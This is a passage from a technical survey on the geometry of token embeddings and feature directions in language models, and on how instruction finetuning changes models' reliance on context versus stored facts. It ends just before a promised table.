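*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the output table that raise the scores of frequent tokens. The embeddings of frequent tokens also tend to vary less during training. For Pythia and SmolLM2, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reports a correlation of about −0.5 between the variance of a token's embedding across checkpoints and the logarithm of the token's frequency.

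*Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (2022) found that the names of countries mentioned more often in the training data have lower average cosine similarity to other country names. Frequency explained only about 8% of the variation. The comparison included country names placed in identical sentences, so the result is better evidence about later layers than about the embedding table.

Token frequency complicates the measurement of roles. If the answers in a dataset are well-known cities and the subjects are obscure people, the two groups will differ along the frequency directions. That difference would then look like a role direction even if the model had none.

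### Overlap and model width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the output tables of models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They scaled every row to length 1 and averaged the squared cosines over all pairs of rows. The average fell roughly in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the model width. The points are noisy, and the paper does not fit a line to them.

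For a large vocabulary, $1/d$ is also the Welch floor and the value for random vectors, so the trend suggests that real tables stay within some factor of the best possible spacing. Luisto's figures show that this factor can be large. The average squared cosine, calculated as the square of the mean cosine plus the variance, is 0.076 for GPT-2, or 58 times $1/768$. For GPT-2 medium it is 0.098, or 100 times $1/1{,}024$, so overlap increases with width between these two models. Both models have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same table for input and output.

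Nearly all of this comes from the common mean. The variance alone is $2.2/d$ in GPT-2 and $2.3/d$ in GPT-2 medium. In Luisto's survey, it is between $1.8/d$ and $2.3/d$ for the three T5 models, but between $5/d$ and $10/d$ for the four BERT models. So in GPT-2 and T5, the variance of the overlap shrinks with width about as it would for random vectors, while the common mean depends on how the model was trained.

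Liu and colleagues propose that these overlaps explain why larger models have lower loss. In the same four model families, the part of the loss that depends on width $d$ fell as $d^{-0.91}$, close to the $1/d$ of their toy model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that matching exponents don't identify the mechanism, and that Liu and colleagues' geometric argument assumes roughly isotropic directions. In the GPT-2 measurements, the directions meet that assumption only after one subtracts the mean.

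### Overlaps that follow meaning

In some model families, the remaining overlaps are similar across separately trained models, which would not happen if they were accidents of random initialisation. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) computed all pairwise cosines between the embeddings of 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the results across models with the same vocabulary. Correlations were high for most GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, even between models of different widths, but low for Gemma 2.

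The larger Llama 3 models have separate input and output embedding tables. Their output tables agreed closely with those of other model sizes, but their input tables did not. This is again consistent with input tables keeping much of their random initial arrangement.

Each Llama 3 model also had a correlation close to 1 with its instruction-tuned version. Instruction finetuning therefore leaves the angles between embeddings almost unchanged, which supports the proofs' assumption that embeddings stay fixed during finetuning.

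Shravan looked up the five tokens nearest to words such as "run" and "nation" in the embedding tables of the six newer models, after subtracting the mean. About two thirds of these tokens were the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or a punctuation mark. So the direction described as private in the finetuning proof is partly shared by several tokens for the same word.

Token embeddings group by meaning as well as spelling. In GPT-2 medium, Lee and colleagues found "Mazda", "Hyundai" and "Toyota" near "Nissan", and other years near "2018". *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) sorted the output table of OLMoE-1B-7B into clusters such as economic terms, supernatural beings and bees.

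These groupings account for only part of each vector. Lee and colleagues counted how many dimensions are needed to explain 95% of the variation among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. The count was 599 for "Nissan" and 508 for the number 56, compared with about 605 around a random point. So even when a token's neighbours are closely related, they vary in almost as many dimensions as the neighbours of a random point.

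Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, estimated dimension differently, from how fast the number of tokens around a given token grows with distance. Orthogonal vectors of equal length would all be the same distance apart, so this number would jump at that distance instead of growing gradually. In the input tables of four models, the estimates varied widely from token to token. At short distances the median was 48 for Mistral-7B and 4,096 for Llemma-7B, although these models have the same vocabulary and width. For 33 to 68 tokens in each model, a formal test rejected the hypothesis that the embeddings around the token form a smooth surface. These results rule out evenly spaced embeddings, but they don't provide the cosines between particular groups of tokens.

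The evidence for countries and cities consists of examples. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) trained text models for comparison with models of DNA. In one of the text models, the five nearest neighbours of "France" were "Spain", "Italy", "Paris", "Germany" and "French". *Next Semantic Scale Prediction via Hierarchical Diffusion Language Models* (2025) sorts a vocabulary into 32 clusters, and the clusters it lists look more favourable to role directions. One contains "China", "Japan" and "Canada", and another contains "London", "Boston" and "Toronto", but also "England" and "Texas".

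The closeness of the France and Paris embeddings matters for the finetuning proof because the two tokens are the subject and context of the same example. One such pair hardly changes the average between-role cosine $b$, but it weakens the example's effect on itself, and that effect drives the later fall in attention to the context. If matching pairs have cosine $q$, the factor $2-w_C-w_S$ in the formula for the effect becomes $2-w_C-w_S-2(q-b)$. With the proof's cosines and $q=0.3$, the factor drops from 1 to 0.4.

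### Measuring the role directions

No published work seems to measure within-role and between-role cosines for entity names in an embedding table. The proof by Goyal and colleagues sets the within-role cosine to ½ and the between-role cosine to 0. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) similarly compares cities in the same country with cities in different countries, but it studies BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 as contextual models and doesn't separate subjects from answers.

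Averages over whole embedding tables don't establish whether the assumed cosines hold for names, which are a small part of the vocabulary. But a between-role cosine of exactly 0 is unlikely in GPT-2, where the average pair of tokens has a cosine of 0.27. A within-role cosine of ½ would be more than four standard deviations above that average, which is possible for closely related tokens but far from typical.

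This would be easy to measure with 50 countries and their capitals, each a single token with a leading space. The measurement needs the average cosine between different countries ($w_S$), between different capitals ($w_C$), and between countries and other countries' capitals ($b$). The initial shift of attention depends on $w_C+w_S-2b$, which is 1 in the proof. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this quantity would have mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.0009, so even a weak role direction would be detectable.

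Several details could distort the result:

- Subtracting the common mean before computing the cosines enlarges the contrast. If the raw cosines were 0.35 within roles and 0.27 between them, the contrast would be 0.16, and centring would raise it to about 0.22.
- A difference in frequency could pass for a difference in role, so the two lists need tokens of similar frequency.
- Countries and capitals differ in meaning as well as role. A test of roles in general would include several relations, and names such as Paris that can have either role.
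- Models multiply each coordinate by a learned factor before attention, so the cosines should also be computed after this step.

With a contrast of 0.16, attention on an unseen context would rise only from 0.50 to 0.54 at the learning rate that gave 0.73 in the proof's geometry. A larger learning rate could compensate, so the contrast alone doesn't determine whether finetuning has a noticeable effect.

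### Names split into several tokens

The proofs give each subject one embedding, but many names consist of several tokens. A common workaround is to average the tokens' vectors, as Shravan did for words that a model's vocabulary splits. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) does the same with older word vectors and notes that such averages cannot distinguish people or places with the same name.

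Averaging also creates overlaps unrelated to roles. If all token embeddings were orthogonal and had length 1, the averages for "New York" and "New Orleans" would have cosine ½, because they share one of their two tokens. Goyal and colleagues assume this same cosine within a role, but here it comes from spelling. Shravan saw a related distortion when several test words began with the same fragment, which inflated their similarity.

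An attention head, however, scores each token of a name separately instead of averaging them equally, so a longer name starts with more attention. If the subject has three tokens, the context has one and all scores are equal, the context receives 0.25 of the attention instead of the 0.50 it would receive with a one-token subject. Raising the context token's score by 1 relative to each subject token increases its share to only 0.48, instead of 0.73.

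A one-layer model also can't store some facts about names with several tokens, whatever its embeddings. Take four invented people, where John Adams and Anna Smith are British, while John Smith and Anna Adams are Canadian. The head adds up a contribution from each token. Write $f$ for how much a token favours "British" over "Canadian", including its unnormalised attention weight, and $g$ for the contribution of the rest of the prompt. The first two facts require

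$$f(\text{John})+f(\text{Adams})+g>0,\qquad f(\text{Anna})+f(\text{Smith})+g>0,$$

and the other two require

$$f(\text{John})+f(\text{Smith})+g<0,\qquad f(\text{Anna})+f(\text{Adams})+g<0.$$

Both pairs of inequalities have the same sum on the left, which would have to be positive and negative at once. Orthogonal embeddings don't help, because the model never combines the two parts of a name.

Deeper models can combine the tokens of a name in their early layers. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searches language models for single neurons that correspond to particular entities. All the neurons it lists for places are in the first five layers. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" share a neuron. The model may be mapping different names to one entity, but the neuron could also be responding to the token "Japan", which both names contain. If early layers assemble names, the closest equivalent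 of a subject embedding in a full-size model is a vector inside the network, and its angles to the vectors for other subjects can't be read from the embedding table.

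## Feature directions measured inside released language models

The vectors inside a language model combine many properties of the text, and interpretability researchers look for a separate direction for each property. Most published evidence on whether these feature directions are orthogonal comes from the model's last layer, and the results depend heavily on how researchers measure angles.

### Finding a feature direction

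The simplest method is a difference of means, in which researchers average the vectors of inputs that have a property, average those of inputs that lack it, and subtract. For the output table, they can average the differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen". A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, and its weights form a direction. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each vector as a sum of only a few of them.

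These methods can give different answers when features overlap. Suppose that going from male to female words moves the output vector by $(1, 0)$, and going from English to French moves it by $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the model's final internal vector raises the scores of female words relative to male ones by 1, but it also raises French words relative to English ones by 0.6. A vector that changes only the gender must be orthogonal to the French direction, as $(0.8, -0.6)$ is. Adding $(0, 1)$ changes only the language. The two word directions have cosine 0.6 and the two vectors that change one property at a time have cosine −0.6, yet either pair could reasonably be called the feature directions.

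### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training does not settle which angles are the right ones. A model scores the next token $y$ after the text $x$ by the inner product $\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)$ of its final internal vector and the token's row in the output table. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves every score unchanged. In the example above,

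$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

turns the two word directions into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The model makes the same predictions, but the cosine has gone from 0.6 to 0.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. Orthogonality is not one of these properties, so it can hold in one model and fail in another with the same output probabilities. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the idea of concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

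Park and colleagues choose an inner product by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't make both changes. A causal inner product is one under which all causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To estimate it, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with that of any separable one. This narrows the choice but still leaves $d$ free numbers, and they take the simplest option:

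$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma'.$$

The covariance is taken over the whole vocabulary. Using this product is equivalent to stretching and squeezing the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction (whitening the output table), then measuring ordinary angles.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, including verb forms, gender, capitalisation and four language pairs. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much more closely than differences between random words did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, and the larger overlaps were mainly between related concepts, such as different verb forms.

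One of the 27 concepts, the country-capital relation, comes close to measuring the quantity used in the finetuning proof. For 15 pairs such as Austria and Vienna, Park and colleagues projected each pair's difference onto the average difference of the other pairs. The inner product of two such differences expands to one capital-capital overlap plus one country-country overlap, minus two mixed overlaps, so the average projection is roughly proportional to $w_C+w_S-2b$. This is the contrast between within-role and between-role overlap that drives the initial rise in attention. The projections were strongly skewed towards positive values, so capitals share a component that sets them apart from countries. But Park and colleagues measured output embeddings under the causal inner product, while the attention part of the proof uses ordinary inner products between input embeddings.

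Under the ordinary inner product, most separable concepts in Llama 2 were still close to orthogonal, although the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many others. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product did not reflect meaning, but the causal one still did. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same embedding table for input and output.

Proofs about training depend on the ordinary inner product, because it determines how much a gradient step on one token affects another. Replacing $\phi$ with $A\phi$ and adjusting the next matrix to compensate preserves the predictions but changes this inner product. Two concepts that are orthogonal only after whitening can therefore still interfere during finetuning by gradient descent.

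### Nested concepts

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the approach to concepts such as "animal", which has no natural opposite and cannot vary independently of "mammal". They require that adding the animal vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to the model's final vector makes animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. It follows that every animal word has the same inner product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ and that, with a suitable choice of origin, all other words have inner product zero. They scale $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ so that its inner product with each animal word equals the vector's squared length.

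The difference $\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}$ then moves probability from other animals to mammals. Adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ must not affect that balance, so

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}.$$

By the same argument, $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ is orthogonal to $\ell_{\text{bird}}-\ell_{\text{mammal}}$. This is called hierarchical orthogonality. The vectors for nested concepts still overlap, because the mammal vector is the animal vector plus something orthogonal to it. If both parts have the same length, "mammal" and "animal" have cosine 0.71. "Mammal" and "bird" then have cosine 0.5, provided that their remaining parts are orthogonal. Goyal and colleagues gave their subject embeddings this form, with one half shared and the other half private. The theorem does not require the vectors for two alternatives such as "country" and "city" to be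 orthogonal, as $\theta_S$ and $\theta_C$ are in the proof.

Park and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma-2B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words. The inner products of the remaining words with this vector were mostly close to the predicted value, while those of random words were near zero. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to zero. In Gemma-2B, this cosine was no longer close to zero when they centred the output table but didn't whiten it.

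They also added vectors for contrasts between parent concepts to Gemma's final vector and measured how much this changed the score differences between pairs of words.

| Contrast added | Change between those categories | Contrast that should not change | Its change |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal → reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| fluid → solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal → food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
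| scientist → contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete → player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The averages fit the theory well, but individual word pairs less so. A shift of 1.2, which is one standard deviation in the first row, would change a 50/50 choice between a mammal and a reptile to 77/23.

### How much of this orthogonality comes from whitening

Whitening spreads word vectors apart regardless of what the words mean. Whitening $k$ vectors in $d$ dimensions makes all $d$ nonzero eigenvalues of their Gram matrix equal. If the whitened vectors also have equal length, their average squared cosine reaches the Welch minimum. For Gemma's 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, the typical cosine is then 0.022, even if the embedding table is untrained.

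*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, centres its criticism on this. The critics ran the code from the nested-concepts paper and found the same right angles for emotions, for meaningless categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly") and for a random, untrained output table. They also give an example with six tokens in six dimensions, where whitening makes all six vectors orthogonal, so any invented hierarchy of categories should satisfy the theorem. As written, the example breaks one of the theorem's equations because it represents a category by the sum of its token vectors, but the argument works if the sums are replaced with averages.

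If word vectors are orthogonal and of equal length, the child-minus-parent difference is orthogonal to the parent even when the categories are arbitrary. Suppose 100 words have orthogonal vectors of length 1. Call all 100 the parent category and any 20 of them the child category. The parent's average vector has squared length 1/100, and its inner product with the child's average is also 1/100, so the difference between the two averages is orthogonal to the parent's. The appendix to the paper on nested concepts contains the same derivation.

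In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the post, one of the paper's authors accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and described several new ones. In one, a randomly chosen category replaces the true parent, and the cosine is then far from zero. This result is less informative than it looks, since random directions would fail the test precisely because they are orthogonal. If two vectors $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal and equally long, $u-v$ has cosine −0.71 with $v$. The control shows that the test is not trivial to pass, but it doesn't rule out the explanation from nested word lists.

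A second control does address that explanation. Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words and estimated parent and child from separately drawn 70% samples, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The shuffled vectors then gave cosines around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. In the example with 100 and 20 orthogonal words, this sampling gives a cosine of about −0.14. If half of every word's squared length lies along a direction common to the whole category, the cosine is about −0.02, because both samples recover that direction. The real cosines therefore stay near zero because the vectors for words in a category point partly in the same direction.

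The cosines between sibling categories support this reading. "Mammal" and "bird" had clearly similar vectors in Gemma-2B, but sibling categories were nearly orthogonal after shuffling. Whitening limits only the average overlap over the whole vocabulary, and a few hundred animal words are too few to affect that average much. The criticism therefore undermines orthogonality as evidence about what the model has learned, but not the evidence for shared directions.

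The critics expected opposite emotions to have opposite vectors but found joy and sadness nearly orthogonal. An author replied that the plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. According to the critics, the authors also argued that a text can make both "joy" and "sad" more likely, so the two concepts may be separable. The critics are still concerned that, in practice, subtracting sadness doesn't add joy if the two vectors are orthogonal.

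### Why prediction might produce separate directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask why concepts have directions in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their model, each token stands for one combination of $m$ yes-or-no concepts, and a text fixes some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

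If a text fixes the gender as female, "king" should have probability zero. The softmax can only approach zero, so training keeps increasing the score difference between "queen" and "king", and between the words in every other pair that differs only in gender. The same context vectors drive these changes in every pair. Jiang and colleagues prove that under gradient descent on this part of the problem, the vector differences between paired words all converge to one direction. When the context vectors train too, the difference between them aligns with that direction, provided that all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long. Random vectors in many dimensions nearly meet this condition, and simulations suggest that it isn't needed.

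They prove that unrelated concepts have orthogonal directions if the model reproduces the relevant probabilities exactly and each concept has the same direction on the context and output sides. They note that in real models a concept's two directions can differ, and a combination of concepts may not correspond to exactly one token.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and equally many dimensions, the average cosine between different word pairs for the same concept was 0.97 or higher. Directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal, even when the concepts were correlated. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the large inner products needed to produce near-zero probabilities. Suppose fixing one concept moves the probability of a second from 30% to 70%, a change of 1.7 in log-odds, while the model gives whichever value of the first concept is ruled out a probability of 0.1%.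 Switching the first concept from one value to the other then takes a change of 13.8 in log-odds. If each concept's direction is the same in the embedding and unembedding spaces, and the directions have equal length, the cosine between the two concepts is only $1.7/13.8=0.12$, despite their strong correlation. Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that a model treats two concepts as independent.

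Jiang and colleagues also measured directions for the same 27 concepts in Llama 2, using ordinary inner products. Directions for the same concept had nontrivial alignment, and those for different concepts were almost orthogonal. The researchers then compared the word directions with the model's final vectors for book passages in pairs of languages, such as French and Spanish. The matching language concepts aligned best, though with lower cosines than in the simulations.

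### What stays the same in "invariant" directions

Two papers from 2026 report invariant directions inside language models. Both use "invariant" in a different sense from Goyal and colleagues, who use it for a direction common to all subject tokens.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) defines a feature as invariant if it occupies the same subspace in every context. For example, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" should both have a component along one France direction. The paper argues that a feature must be invariant if a later part of the model reads it through a linear map. This is nearly true by definition, because if the readout is an inner product with a vector $w$, contexts with the same output must have the same component along $w$. The argument places no limit on the angle between the France direction and the Japan direction.

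They tested the idea on four models by comparing each attention head's output for a class name with its outputs for descriptions that avoid the name. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the name was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 91.5% of heads for countries and 97.6% for animals. They then used the names alone to classify descriptions of five countries. The best head was 83% accurate in Llama 3 and 38% accurate in GPT-2 small, compared with 20% for random guessing. Picking the best of Llama 3's 1,024 heads inflates the result somewhat, but if each head made 195 independent random guesses, the best would reach only about 29%.

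Before classifying, Saurez and colleagues subtracted the average over all class names to remove what the names have in common, such as being a country. The finetuning proof relies on that common part.

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, study stability under paraphrase. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each around one original such as "What is the official language of France?". A group has 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning, for example a question about France's currency. Subtracting the original's internal vector from each variant's gives two covariance matrices, $S_{\text{sp}}$ for paraphrases and $S_{\text{sc}}$ for changes of meaning. The invariant directions $v$ are those with the largest $\mu$ in

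$$S_{\text{sc}}\,v=\mu\,S_{\text{sp}}\,v,$$

which vary a lot with meaning and little with wording. (In practice, they add a small constant to the diagonal of $S_{\text{sp}}$ to make the problem solvable.)

In nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, only 1% to 2.3% of the squared distance between the averages of two groups lay outside the invariant subspace. For a random displacement and a subspace of 32 out of 4,096 dimensions, that share would be 99%. Replacing the invariant part of one sentence's vector with another's also changed the next-token probabilities. The KL divergence between the original and new probabilities, which is zero if they are identical, was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it was from the same group but had a different meaning, and about 0.98 when it was from another group.

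The method makes the invariant subspace and the remaining "nuisance" subspace orthogonal, so their orthogonality is not an empirical finding. Swapping the nuisance parts also changed the output, which suggests they still contain some meaning. Each group has its own subspace, so the result does not establish one set of directions for the whole model.

| Source | "Invariant" means unchanged across | What happens to a component common to all subjects |
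|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | different subject tokens | it is the invariant direction |
| Saurez and colleagues | contexts that express the same feature | the classifier subtracts it |
| Dasgupta and colleagues | paraphrases of one sentence | it cancels when all variants contain it |

One-hot embeddings show how different these meanings are. If "France" always had the same one-hot vector, that vector would be perfectly stable across contexts and paraphrases but orthogonal to the one-hot vector for "Japan".

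### Overlaps between sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder usually learns more directions than the layer has dimensions, so some of them must overlap. The results on nested concepts predict much larger overlaps for some features. If an autoencoder learns separate features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird", Park and colleagues expect their directions to be strongly aligned and hard to separate. They suggest using "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" instead. That would remove the overlap between parent and child, but a text about mammals would then activate two features instead of one, and autoencoders are trained to keep few features active.

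Bricken and colleagues observed in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that a larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several more specific ones with similar directions. The overlap between learned features therefore depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, not only on the language model.

Saurez and colleagues counted shared features instead of measuring angles. They trained autoencoders on descriptions of animals without the class names, then compared the 32 features most active for a class name with the 32 most frequent among its descriptions. The lists shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. This shows that a class name and its descriptions activate similar features, but not whether the features for mammals and birds are orthogonal, or how many of the shared features are common to all animals.

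### Subjects and relations in the middle layers

Park and colleagues derive the causal inner product from the link between the last layer and the output table. They leave open the geometry of earlier layers, where factual recall happens in full-size models.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva and colleagues traced this process by blocking attention between chosen positions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Early layers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject does, and attention heads in later layers then extract the requested attribute. This resembles the one-layer model of Goyal and colleagues, except that several layers produce the subject's vector.

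*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2024) found that for many but not all relations, a single matrix plus a constant vector approximately maps the subject's middle-layer vector to the answer's vector. A good fit doesn't show whether all the subjects' vectors share a common direction, because the constant vector can account for it. The map can also fit well when different subjects' vectors overlap, as long as their differences still identify the answer.

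Both studies tested how a model recalls a fact when no context contradicts it. They had no competing context vectors to compare with the subject vectors, so the contrast $w_C+w_S-2b$ in the middle layers remains unmeasured. The evidence on linear readout may not settle it either. Saurez and colleagues caution that their argument covers what attention heads copy and what the output table reads, while features that decide where a head attends may behave differently. The shared directions in the finetuning proof act through the key-query matrix, which determines where a head attends.

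## Tests of the predictions in full-size models

The available tests of the finetuning proof are indirect because they don't measure the contrast $w_C+w_S-2b$ inside full-size models. They check whether large models behave like the one-layer model even though the large models' embeddings violate its assumptions. A match supports the embedding assumption only if the prediction depends on that assumption. Knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model's weights, allows a more direct test because the editing formula explicitly includes the overlap between two facts.

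### Context reliance during instruction finetuning

Goyal and colleagues finetuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three instruction datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, and reported results for six of the nine combinations. Every 50 steps, they asked the model questions with a context that contradicts a well-known fact. One context describes how the Afghan government moved from Kabul to Herat after an earthquake in 2030, and the question asks for the capital of Afghanistan. Context reliance is the share of answers that contain the answer given in the context, which is Herat in this example.

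During finetuning, Llama2-7B's context reliance rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, while scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension kept improving. An explicit instruction to answer only from the context didn't prevent the fall. Most runs used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, but full finetuning gave the same pattern.

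To find the examples responsible, Goyal and colleagues first kept only the Alpaca examples that include a context, about 30% of the dataset. Context reliance still rose and then fell. It also fell when they finetuned on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset in which the context contains the answer word for word. They then removed the quarter of Alpaca examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the context. Context reliance barely fell after that, and the same filter eliminated the fall on SQuAD. The smaller dataset doesn't explain this, because context reliance still fell when they removed the 70% or so of Alpaca examples without a context. However, filtering out the easily predicted examples lowered scores on the standard tests.

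### Which results depend on the embeddings

The filter experiment supports the theory's argument about the loss, which is that the known examples dominate it once the model has mostly learned the context-critical ones. This argument applies to any model that can answer in two ways, whatever the angles between its embeddings.

On its own, however, it doesn't quite explain a rise followed by a fall. If finetuning could change only one number, the model's general preference for the context over the subject, small gradient steps would move that number steadily towards its best value. Context reliance could then rise or fall, but not reverse. For a reversal, something else must reduce the loss on the context-critical examples during finetuning. The private directions do this in the proof, and memorisation of the new answers can do it in actual finetuning, with neither requiring exactly orthogonal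 embeddings.

Goyal and colleagues came closest to testing the proof's setting, in which the value matrix is frozen, when they finetuned only the query and key matrices. If memorisation caused most of the fall in context reliance, freezing the other weights should have prevented most of it. Context reliance improved on questions about fictional world events but not on altered biographies or famous sayings, so memorisation may explain part of the fall on the first test and little on the other two. Training so few of the weights can also hurt performance on standard benchmarks.

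The geometry matters more for explaining why the shift reaches facts outside the finetuning data. In a full-size model, the prompt template and the early layers could both help spread the shift, so the observed transfer is evidence for some shared component, but not for a particular set of angles between embeddings.

Goyal and colleagues also averaged the attention on the context over all layers of Llama2-7B while finetuning it on Alpaca. The average rose and then fell, as the proof predicts. They make no causal claim, because earlier layers in a deep network copy context information to other positions, so a head that attends to the subject may be picking up that information there. To test the geometry, researchers would have to find the shared directions for contexts and subjects and track how the key-query matrices change along them.

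The one-layer model doesn't explain well why adding counterfactual examples to Alpaca, equal to 10% of its size, cut accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. In that model, these examples increase attention to the context, which should help on SQuAD because the context contains the right answer. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the added data discourages answers that agree with known facts. This would differ from learning to trust the context, and changes in attention between context and subject can't represent it. With TULU, where the added examples made up only 1% of the data, SQuAD accuracy didn't change significantly, but context reliance hardly improved either.

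### Chat templates

Instruction finetuning can also weaken a model's use of context when no known fact competes with it. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. They tested eight open models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, before and after instruction finetuning. Most made more errors afterwards.

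Much of the loss disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. In a middle-layer attention head that retrieves context, the template reduced attention to the user's text and increased attention to the reply. When they shifted attention back towards the user's text, recall rose to 93.8%, but accuracy on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, fell slightly.

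A word has the same entry in the embedding table whether or not the prompt has a template, so the template changes how the model treats that word only through what the layers compute. If the model has a shared direction for "text supplied by the user", it must arise inside the network, and measuring the embedding table wouldn't reveal it. The competition also differs from the one in the proof, because the user's text competes with the model's own unfinished reply instead of with a subject.

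Wang and colleagues blame training examples that the model can answer without the user's text, much as Goyal and colleagues do. They scored examples by how strongly the reply's tokens attended to that text. At their chosen threshold, only 10% of instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM counted as context-dependent. They added a special token to these instructions during finetuning and to every prompt during testing. Accuracy on SQuAD improved by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Sentence retrieval improved most for Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, from 34% to 70%, but that model's score for general instruction following fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

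In the one-layer model, a special token like this would help by changing the query. Examples without the token would then have less influence on prompts that contain it, just as finetuning on one relation has less effect on another when their embeddings are nearly orthogonal.

### Training with and without context

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, finetuned two versions of each of three models on a dataset of 29,000 examples. One version saw relevant documents with the instructions and the other did not. On questions whose context contradicts a known fact, the version trained with documents was more accurate:

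| Model | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The version of Llama 3.1 trained with documents attended most to the context for 61% of the tokens it generated, compared with 24% for the other version. The version trained with documents did worse when the test supplied none. In a further experiment with false facts, models trained without context memorised the false facts more strongly and lost more of their earlier knowledge. The loss argument explains this without any assumption about embeddings. When the context already supplies the answer, little error remains for the stored facts to correct.

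These results agree with the prediction by Goyal and colleagues that pure recall examples shift attention towards the subject. They don't test the later fall, because Lee and colleagues compared finished models instead of following one model through training. Lee and colleagues also compared the internal vectors for the same question with and without its context. The average cosine similarity was 0.83 in the model trained without documents and 0.55 in the one trained with them. These values measure how strongly the context changes the vectors, but not how contexts and subjects overlap.

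Training with relevant documents can also be overdone. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) finetuned Qwen3 models with up to eight relevant documents per question. The models became more accurate when given documents that supported the right answer, but less accurate without documents and easier to mislead with false ones.

### Tests on newer models

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of three newer models. It presented each false fact either as one short sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or as a longer passage with invented evidence. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model followed the false context.

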